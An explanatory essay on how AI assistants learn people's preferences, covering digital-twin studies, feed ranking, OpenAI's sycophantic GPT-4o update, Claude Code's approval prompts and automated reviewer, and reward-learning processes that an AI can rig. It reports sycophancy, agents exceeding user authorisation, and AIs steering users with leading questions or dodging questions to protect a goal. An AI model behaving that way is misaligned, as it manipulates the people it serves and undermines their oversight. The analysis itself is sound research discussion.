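*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. The first test looked promising: the twins' accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. But the test did not include twins built only from demographic facts, so it could not show how much the other answers improved accuracy.

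Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2026. Of those invited, 1,784 took part in at least one study. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a certain job. The researchers registered the studies and outcomes in advance, which made it harder to select flattering results. They then compared the twins with simpler predictors.

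| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The extra answers helped the twins tell people apart only slightly. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.197 means they could identify which of two people gave the higher answer 56% of the time, compared with 55% for twins with only the demographic facts. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The best version of the twins reached a correlation of 0.232.

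These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues. The two studies used different models, data and scores, but I think most of the difference comes from the questions. Both teams also trained a conventional statistical model on other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Park and colleagues' model got 72.6% of the survey answers right, almost the same as the best twins. The correlation for Peng and colleagues' model stayed below 0.29, even after training on 650 people. People's opinions on religion or politics seem to correlate with much else they say, whereas a large questionnaire may contain little information about whether they would share a particular article.

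A better language model alone may not solve the problem, because no model can work out how Dana would react to something if the data about her don't show it. But a language model can predict an answer to a new question without seeing other people's answers to it, which is useful when nobody has faced the question before. Peng and colleagues' twins achieved about the same correlation as a statistical model trained on 180 such answers.

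### Whom the twins get wrong

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the mistakes digital twins make, so a person can't safely use her twin's average score to decide how much to trust it.

The twins differed from one another less than real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those the language model would give without any personal data than to the person's own. They also relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic facts and 0.252 from those of the real people.

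Digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious habits were far from the middle. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a related pattern in several sets of tasks. Twins tended to underestimate high answers and overestimate low ones, with larger errors for more extreme answers. A twin is likely to make a person with unusual wishes seem more ordinary than she is, and she has the most to lose when somebody else decides for her.

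The twins' answers also had biases of their own. For example, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms than people's answers were, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An assistant with this bias might overestimate how happy Dana would be to let it decide for her, which is one of the most important things for it to predict correctly.

Finally, twins tended to be better informed and more rational than the people they represented. Zhang and Ma give an extreme example from a test of anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Twins based on the model Qwen 2.5 Max mostly ignored the number and gave the correct answer, 54, over 99.9% of the time.

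Richer data can reduce some of these distortions. Park and colleagues' twins, built from both interviews and survey answers, matched the real person's answers on 73% of questions and a generic twin's on 64%, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins matched the generic twin more often. The extra data also removed about half of the distortion on seven of eight measures, compared with using demographic facts alone, but it did not make the twins less rational in economic games.

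### Choices in experiments

The economic games are especially relevant here because participants' choices affected what they earned. In one, a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. Across the five games, guessing the average for everyone was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins with the most data were off by 0.29, while people's later choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. Two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire therefore improved predictions of what people said about society, but not of their choices in these games.

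Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, describes a similar limit in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality*. He says a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person, but does seem to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes. Those attitudes may not match the person's decisions, since someone can sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money when asked to share it.

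Zhang and Ma also found that high accuracy could hide poor predictions of individuals. In 17 tasks about judgment and decision-making, the models they tested had average accuracies of 68% to 72%. But most correlations across people were below 0.3, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. The twins scored much higher when the researchers compared each person's pattern of answers across questions with the twin's. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting what nearly everyone prefers, such as a holiday over a visit to the dentist.

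The real participants showed 16 well-known effects on judgment, such as the influence of how a choice is worded. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one hypothetical case, people decided whether to accept a vaccine that carried a small risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% for the five models with reported figures. If an assistant booked vaccinations from such predictions, it would book them for more than three-quarters of the people who would refuse. The twins were meant to predict what people would choose, so their low refusal rates are errors even if accepting the vaccine is the better choice.

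#### Centaur

The models may need training in predicting choices. Binz and colleagues tried this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, Binz's team further trained a Llama language model on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The training improved its predictions for people who were not in the training data and for new kinds of task.

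Critics suspect that some of Centaur's success comes from shortcuts. Suppose Dana chooses between two slot machines 100 times. If she has picked the left one on nine of her last ten turns, a model can predict her next choice fairly well by continuing the pattern, without using any information about the game. As with Dana's Thursday noodles, this shortcut works only until she has a new reason to choose differently. Researchers could test for it by changing the instructions so that the aim is to lose money. People would then choose differently, and a model that bases its predictions on the task should change them before it is given any of the new choices.

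Peng and colleagues found a likely example of a related shortcut in ordinary language models. People tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one that tested it, probably because they had learned the famous result from their training text.

Centaur also does not seem to make better twins so far. When Peng and colleagues used it in place of GPT-4.1, the twins did worse. They caution that this may have been due to the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, or to the way they presented the data. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report a later finding by Binz and colleagues that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes its choices less like people's. Telling such an assistant to play a certain person did not improve its predictions of individuals. Most of the twins in this section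 are assistants playing a person, so this training may partly explain why they are too rational.

### Averages are easier than individuals

Companies often want to know what share of customers would buy something, rather than whether a particular customer would. An AI can predict that share accurately and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose half of a town's residents would accept an offer. An AI that predicts "yes" for a random half of them gets the total right but is wrong about roughly half of the residents. If 90% would accept, predicting "yes" for everyone is right about 90% of individuals but overstates the total.

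The results for averages are better than those for individuals, but still mixed. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, averaged across outcomes. We could expect about the same accuracy from asking eight to ten people. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins with the most data ranked the effects by size very well but typically overestimated them almost fivefold.

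*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that AI estimates came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less familiar questions, the estimates were off by as much as 12.8 points. The three researchers work for Verasight, a survey company that would lose business if AI could replace its respondents, but their results fit the other evidence that AI does best on well-known questions. Pew Research Center, which also polls people, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

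A system that acts for one person can't rely on errors cancelling out across people. If an assistant orders fish for Dana, who hates it, it doesn't help her that the assistant also ordered meat for someone who wanted fish.

### Routine and rare decisions

Routine decisions are the most promising case because the assistant can watch the same person make the same kind of choice many times. Accuracy still varies by task. Google's route planner matched only about half of car trips exactly, while repeating Dana's last order of washing-up liquid may be right nearly every time.

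Dana may face other decisions only once, such as whether to marry someone, leave her job or invite her brother. She has no record of similar choices, and researchers cannot measure her consistency by having her make the same decision again two weeks later. None of the studies above tested such decisions. They covered opinions, personality, imaginary situations and games in which people could win at most $10 in bonuses. Some of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned serious matters, such as applying for a job, but participants did not have to act on their answers.

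The twins' average accuracy also doesn't show which predictions are likely to be wrong, and an assistant needs to know that. Suppose it predicts 73% of Dana's answers correctly. If each prediction has a 73% chance of being right, it should never buy her a non-refundable train ticket without asking, because in that example it had to be more than 98% sure. But it may instead be 98% sure about 40 decisions in every 100 and only 56% sure about the rest, which gives almost the same average. If those probabilities are right, it can act on the 40 and ask about the others.

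A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 98% probability happen 98% of the time. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict their next actions accurately and with good calibration. This supports letting an assistant handle some routine tasks, but it doesn't show that the assistant's predictions would be well calibrated for decisions unlike any in the record.

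#### An experiment with real decisions

To test whether AI can predict consequential decisions, researchers could recruit people who are about to make one. For example, they could follow 500 people who have received a job offer in another city. Each person would do a long interview and, if they agreed, share their messages and other records. The AI would then estimate the probability that the person will accept the offer, and the researchers would keep this estimate secret until the person had decided, so that it couldn't influence the decision.

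The researchers would also record simpler predictions, such as the most common decision, the prediction of a statistical model that uses only demographic facts, a guess by a close friend or relative, and the person's own forecast. The person's forecast would replace the usual comparison, in which people are asked again two weeks later, because nobody can make the decision twice under the same conditions. If the AI predicted correctly for 85% of the 500 people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so friends and relatives who were right 75% of the time would clearly have done worse.

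The most useful results would come from people who chose differently from most others in their position, because a twin that only predicted the common choice would be wrong about them. The researchers should also separately analyze the predictions that the AI rated at least 98% likely to be right. It would need to get about 150 of these right, with no mistakes, before we could be 95% confident that its error rate on them was below 2%. If only a few of the 500 people were that predictable, the study would have to be larger.

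A very accurate AI might still predict decisions that people come to regret, because a correct prediction does not show whether the choice served the person's values. The researchers could therefore interview everyone again a year later and ask whether they would make the same decision. If Dana took the job because she was flattered and soon wished she hadn't, an assistant that correctly predicted her answer and accepted on her behalf would not have helped her.

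## Whether what people do or what they say is better evidence of what they want

Dana accepted the job because she was flattered. An assistant that learned what she wants from what she does would be misled, but if it had asked her at the time, she might also have said she wanted the job. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Technology companies have learned from both on an enormous scale, and both have misled them.

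### A feed ranked by engagement

Social media companies rely mainly on revealed preferences. They predict whether a user will share a post, reply to it or linger on it, and show the posts with the highest predictions first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

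The table shows the differences between the engagement and chronological feeds, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
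| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The political tweets that engagement ranking selected were much angrier than those a chronological feed would have shown, and users wanted them less. But in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. An analyst who knew only the time spent would have concluded that users preferred engagement ranking.

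Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see others like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

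This drawback may partly reflect the small number of tweets available. Engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them, so a user who would have welcomed tweets from a civil opponent may not have had any to choose. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But nothing suggests that the users misreported what they wanted. Some of them apparently wanted to hear less from their opponents and did not mind seeing them attacked, and better evidence of what those users want would not protect the people being attacked.

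### Impulsive and considered choice

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that a system should infer people's mental states instead of merely predicting their behaviour. They imagine a pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she has been buying only a few small bags. Because she always finishes them, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and she finishes those too. The pantry predicts her eating very well, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

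Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on factors such as water temperature. More echoes would not make up for getting the physics wrong. Similarly, more data about Dana's eating can't replace the psychology needed to work out what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong describe the same problem, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan are more hopeful about it because psychologists already know a good deal about when people act against their own wishes.

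The same problem affects systems that learn from experts. Developers usually train a system to read X-rays by having it predict what radiologists would say. According to research that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so the system also learns to reproduce the errors they make when tired. Developers could allow for this if they recorded how long each radiologist had been working, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no system that does so.

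#### A model of watching too much

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this idea. They assume the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so greed cannot explain the results. Each user has a considered self and an impulsive self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing how visits tend to go.

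Suppose Dana watches cooking videos. Each video is worth v to her while she is interested, and it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each one, she still wants more with probability q. Each video also has a probability p of drawing her into the next on impulse. On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before she has had enough, and then p/(1 − p) more that she gets nothing from:

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

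value of the visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, Dana watches ten videos with interest and gains 10. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the videos harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video draws her into the next (p) | Videos watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 |

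In the last row, she would watch 11.5 unwanted videos on average. Her loss from these would be greater than the 10 she gains from the others, so she stays away. In the platform's data, she watches more and more until she suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

The platform cannot tell from the length of her visits whether it is helping her. If it held her interest for 19 videos on average and never drew her in on impulse, she would still watch 19, but the visit would be worth 19 to her instead of 1.

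Impulsive watching is not always a bad sign. Suppose more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. Dana is best off when p is about 0.68. She watches about 12 videos and gains 14.7, more than she would gain from videos that never tempted her. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.95, and she would watch almost 30 videos and gain nothing.

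The model treats only the considered self's wishes as Dana's real preferences. This is another normative assumption, in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and it can be wrong. For example, someone who resolves every January to read serious novels but reads thrillers all year may simply like thrillers.

#### Using a few answers to interpret a lot of behaviour

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on a certain kind of article but seldom read it to the end, their clicks probably overstate how much they want it. They also suggest surveying a small sample of people and using the answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. Dana's assistant could do this on a smaller scale by asking her once whether she would repeat each of 40 past purchases. If she says yes to 19 of the 20 ordinary groceries but only 8 of the 20 snacks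 she ordered after ten at night, the assistant could keep learning from her grocery orders and stop treating late-night snacks as good evidence of what she wants.

An audit of Facebook shows how useful it can be to ask people what they want. For white users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by Black friends lower, and the reverse was true for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When researchers asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends did not show the same pattern, perhaps because people think more carefully before adding a friend than before clicking on a post. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

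Asking people reduced one kind of favouritism on Facebook but may have strengthened another on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, unlike the racial and religious bias in the Facebook study. If so, asking people to think harder would not remove that preference.

### Ratings and sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

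A rating is an answer to a question, but a user can give it as thoughtlessly as a click. Suppose ChatGPT tells Dana that her angry resignation letter is brave and that she should send it tonight. She may press thumbs-up and regret the letter by the weekend. The rating accurately records that she liked the reply, but OpenAI needed to know whether the reply had helped her.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update. Within three days, it was clear that this had been a mistake, and the company went back to the earlier version.

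What people did and what they said therefore agreed, and both were misleading. Two signals from the same moment can share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change is sensible, but OpenAI had altered several things at once, and neither account gives a figure for how much the ratings contributed.

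### Reactions in chat logs

People seldom press the rating buttons, but they often show in their next message whether an answer was what they wanted. A user who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" has pointed out a fault in a chart without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled such reactions by hand in 109 conversations from two public collections. They found reactions in more than half of users' later messages, and most were complaints or requests for changes.

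Praise was rare, and some of it was misleading. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model do something harmful, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. Training a model to seek praise would have rewarded it for complying with harmful requests.

Complaints looked more useful, so Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to write new answers that took them into account, then trained another model on those answers. This helped with short questions written by researchers, but not with longer, more complex ones.

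Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints help more than such tests suggest. They had a larger and a smaller model revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

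They then gave an AI judge the original request and both revisions, but not the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that their automated scorer preferred an answer based on the complaint to a fresh answer only 19% of the time without seeing the complaint, and 48% of the time after seeing it.

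The complaints contained information that the judge could not work out from the request alone, so it often mispredicted which answer was better. This matters for anyone who hopes to replace people's answers with predicted ones. The evidence is firmer for the planted errors than for the real conversations, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with human checkers on errors the researchers had planted themselves (kappa 0.81), but much less on the real conversations (kappa 0.24). Complaints helped with the planted errors too, raising the smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78%.

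For these tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that expressed personal taste, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. About half of the complaints remained. Removing the others makes sense for training a model that serves everybody, but Dana's assistant would learn the most about her from them.

People can reveal their preferences without stating them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used their webcams to track where they looked. These data raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55%, slightly better than chance, to 64%. This is a real improvement, but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and the method requires a camera pointed at the user's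 face.

### Approving commands in Claude Code

An AI can avoid interpreting vague reactions by describing exactly what it is about to do and asking for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, originally did this before most of the commands it ran on a user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole pieces of work.

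If only 3% of commands were unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. The comparison with plans is suggestive but not decisive, because a user who rejects a plan may only want to change part of it. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic needed commands that users clearly ought to refuse.

One study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks Claude's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands,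 or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Anthropic had called this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the approval rate was 93%. But fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so asking them less often would not have been enough.

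Asking people to approve commands was therefore a very inefficient way to stop dangerous ones. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people with the testers' overall record would have to answer about 7,400 requests for every dangerous command they stopped. Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would also have helped little. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

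Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated reviewer. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

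#### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In August 2026, it made the automated reviewer the default on most of its individual and team plans. Small faults in the design could not explain the gap of 75 percentage points, but an independent group should repeat the experiment. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Programmers whose own files are at risk may read the requests more carefully, though the high approval rate among real users gives little reason to expect them to be much more careful.

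The study also measured whether people and the reviewer caught dangerous commands, which differs from deciding as the user would on reflection. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Some commands that look dangerous are what the user wants, such as deleting a database she no longer needs. To match her decision, the reviewer needs information about what she has authorised.

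Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give permission to overwrite its history.

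Anthropic acknowledged that relying on this reviewer was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every command carefully. In its current documentation, Anthropic still advises against replacing a person's review of sensitive operations with automated review. The experiment supports using automated checks to replace habitual approval much more strongly than it supports using them to replace a decision that someone has thought about.

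### When each kind of evidence deserves trust

How much attention people paid explains more of these results than whether they acted or spoke. People can click on an angry tweet, press thumbs-up or approve a command in about a second, and all three proved to be poor evidence of what they want. They seem to have thought more about adding a friend or responding to a plan. An assistant should therefore record the circumstances of each of Dana's choices and answers, such as the time of day and how long she took, and give less weight to the hurried ones.

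Repetition tends to make people's behaviour better evidence of what they want and their answers worse evidence. Each time Dana orders the same washing-up liquid, her assistant can be more confident that she will want it again. But each time it asks her to approve the order, she is likely to pay less attention. So it should usually learn about frequent choices by watching and ask about rare ones. If she often does something she regrets, it can ask her to set a rule, such as how many bags of crisps to buy each week, instead of asking about every bag. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar approach that ranks people's social media feeds by values they consider important, so they don't have to rate every post.

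People also know more about some questions than others. Dana knows best whether she wants to keep her old photographs, but she may not recognise a command that would erase them. The assistant should ask her whether she wants to delete 4,000 photographs permanently, and rely on a technical check of the command itself. People's behaviour sometimes reflects knowledge they would not think to mention, as with the Nottingham drivers who knew that the gate was always open. By contrast, OpenAI's testers could say that something was wrong with the model even though users' ratings suggested that all was well.

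Choices are usually better evidence than statements when the person choosing bears the consequences. A driver who picks a bad route arrives late, whereas a careless rating has no immediate consequence for the user. But consequences that come later do little to restrain an impulse, as the owner of the pantry discovered. When other people bear the consequences, even Dana's most considered answer shows only what she wants, and the assistant needs another reason to act on it.

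The assistant should take more trouble to resolve these doubts when the stakes are higher. If Dana always buys cheap coffee but says she prefers the expensive kind, it can order one bag and see whether she finishes it. If she has spent years saving for a house and tells the assistant late one night to put all the money into a friend's restaurant, it should point out the conflict, explain what she could lose and ask again the next day. If she still wants to invest then, the assistant should give that answer more weight than her first instruction or her record of saving.

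## What happens when preferences change or the AI influences them

If Dana wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, waiting a day gives her time to change her mind. An assistant that works for her for 20 years will have to deal with much larger changes in what she wants, and it may cause some of them.

### Why an AI needs fresh information

Rohin Shah compares the problem to driving a car from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Engineers could in principle plan every turn of the wheel in advance if they could predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car, but in practice small errors would add up. A car with sensors can detect drift and correct its course, so it can work with a much rougher plan. Control theorists, who study such systems, have proved that a controller with feedback can reach its goal safely despite disturbances of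 limited size, such as gusts of wind. No such guarantee is possible in most environments without feedback.

For an AI, the disturbances are new technologies and circumstances, and the resulting changes in what people want. An assistant that has learned only Dana's current subgoals, such as getting to work by nine, will be of little use to her when she retires. Shah concludes that such an AI needs feedback, meaning any new evidence of what people want, including observation. He adds that the feedback need not be explicit. The AI might collect it simply because finding out what Dana wants is a good way to help her.

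By continuing to watch Dana, the assistant can keep up with changes in her preferences about things she does often, but only if it expects those preferences to change. Suppose it has watched her for 30 evenings, and she ordered takeaway on 24 and cooked on six. As in the earlier example, each evening shifts the odds between her preferring takeaway and her preferring cooking by a factor of four. She then comes to prefer cooking, and cooks on 80% of evenings. If the assistant assumes that preferences never change, it will take about another 30 evenings to think the two possibilities equally likely. If it allows a 1% chance each day that her preference has switched, four home-cooked dinners in a row are enough to convince it. But if a friend who loves to cook visits, it might then wrongly conclude that Dana's preference has changed.

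Observation is much less useful for choices that Dana has not yet faced, such as how to live after a serious illness. Shah also points out that driving is different because the engineers know where the car should go, while people don't fully know what they want. Designers therefore also have to protect the process by which people find out.

The AI may even have a reason to interfere with that process. If it simply maximises its current estimate of Dana's reward function, new evidence could work against its current goal, because a changed estimate would lead it to stop pursuing that goal.

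### Gaining by steering the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AIs that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Suppose Dana's assistant plans her free evenings and is scored on how well it fulfils the wish she states. It is very good at choosing films and would score 9 if she asked for one, but it is a mediocre Portuguese teacher and would score 4 if she asked for a lesson. It would score 0 for giving her the one she didn't ask for.

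If the assistant asks a neutral question, Dana is equally likely to say films or Portuguese. If it asks "Wouldn't you rather relax with a film?", she switches to films four-fifths of the time when she would otherwise have said Portuguese.

| Question | Chance she says films | Expected score, judged by what she says | Expected score, judged by what she would have said to the neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
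| Neutral | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Leading | 90% | 8.5 | 4.9 |

An assistant judged by what Dana says gains 2 points by asking the leading question, although it learns less about her.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Before acting, the AI can average all the reward functions it might end up with, weighting each by its probability. The process is riggable if the AI's choice of action can change this average. Here, the leading question raises the weight on films from 50% to 90%. Honest enquiry can't be expected to shift the average, because someone who expects the evidence to make them more confident of something should already be more confident of it.

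A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the AI's actions cannot change, so asking a question can help the AI learn that function but cannot alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the average goal stays the same and the process is still unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

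Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots that could ask their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward was 10 for fetching some money if banking was the right career and 1 for fetching a stethoscope if medicine was, minus 0.1 for each step. The ordinary robot gave the two careers equal weight until it asked a parent, then adopted the first parent's answer. The other robot pursued the career the mother would name if it went straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct answer.

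| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot did | Its correct reward | The other robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Went to the mother, then fetched the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and fetched the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, with each answer equally likely from each parent | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary robot already knew what its mother would say, but it walked over to hear her answer because the money would count in full only after it did. In the second, it avoided a question because it would have disliked the answer. It valued the money at 5 while the two careers still had equal weight, and hearing "doctor" would have reduced that value to 0.

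One objection is that a well-designed AI would not learn this way. An assistance game treats Dana's preferences as fixed before the assistant acts, and her words as evidence about them, so an assistant that knows leading questions produce unreliable answers gains nothing by asking them. This is a good reason to prefer such models, but the assistant also has to know how its behaviour affects what she says. Someone threatened with a gun may say they are perfectly happy, and an AI that assumed people always report their preferences correctly would conclude that they like being threatened. The objection also assumes that Dana's preferences stay fixed.

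### Using the answer she would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works even for a riggable process, which is to base the AI's goal on what would have happened if it had never been switched on. Suppose people tell an AI to pursue the goal written in an envelope. If somebody wrote that goal an hour ago, the AI can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own. Under the remedy, the goal is whatever somebody would have written in an hour if the AI had never been switched on. The AI could still put a note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing about its goal by doing so.

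The last column of the table about Dana's evenings applies the same idea. When Dana answers "films" to the leading question, there is a four in nine chance that she would have answered "Portuguese" to a neutral one. An assistant judged by her neutral answer therefore does better to ask neutrally.

The easiest way to get an uninfluenced answer is to ask Dana before the assistant starts work, but that answer will go out of date. Designers will then need a prediction of what she would now say if the assistant had never influenced her. After ten years, this means predicting the wishes of a Dana who has spent her evenings differently and perhaps made different friends, and nobody can ask her. Designers could use Christiano's coin flip to choose users at random, withhold the assistant from them for a month, and compare their answers with the predictions. Although this would fairly test predictions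 about a month without the assistant, it would be a poor test of predictions about ten years.

The predictor must also be beyond the assistant's influence. If it learns from conversations that the assistant has steered, the assistant can rig the predictions instead of Dana's answers. Designers must decide in advance what counts as asking her and which influences to remove. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding, and that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. But Shah wants feedback because designers can't foresee everything, so they have to balance that need against protection from manipulation.

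A perfect predictor would remove the assistant's incentive to influence Dana, but the assistant could still change what she wants by accident. The assistant would also have to ignore anything it had helped her learn about herself.

### Earlier and later preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose preferences should count when a person's reward function changes. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could obey the earlier Alice or the later one.

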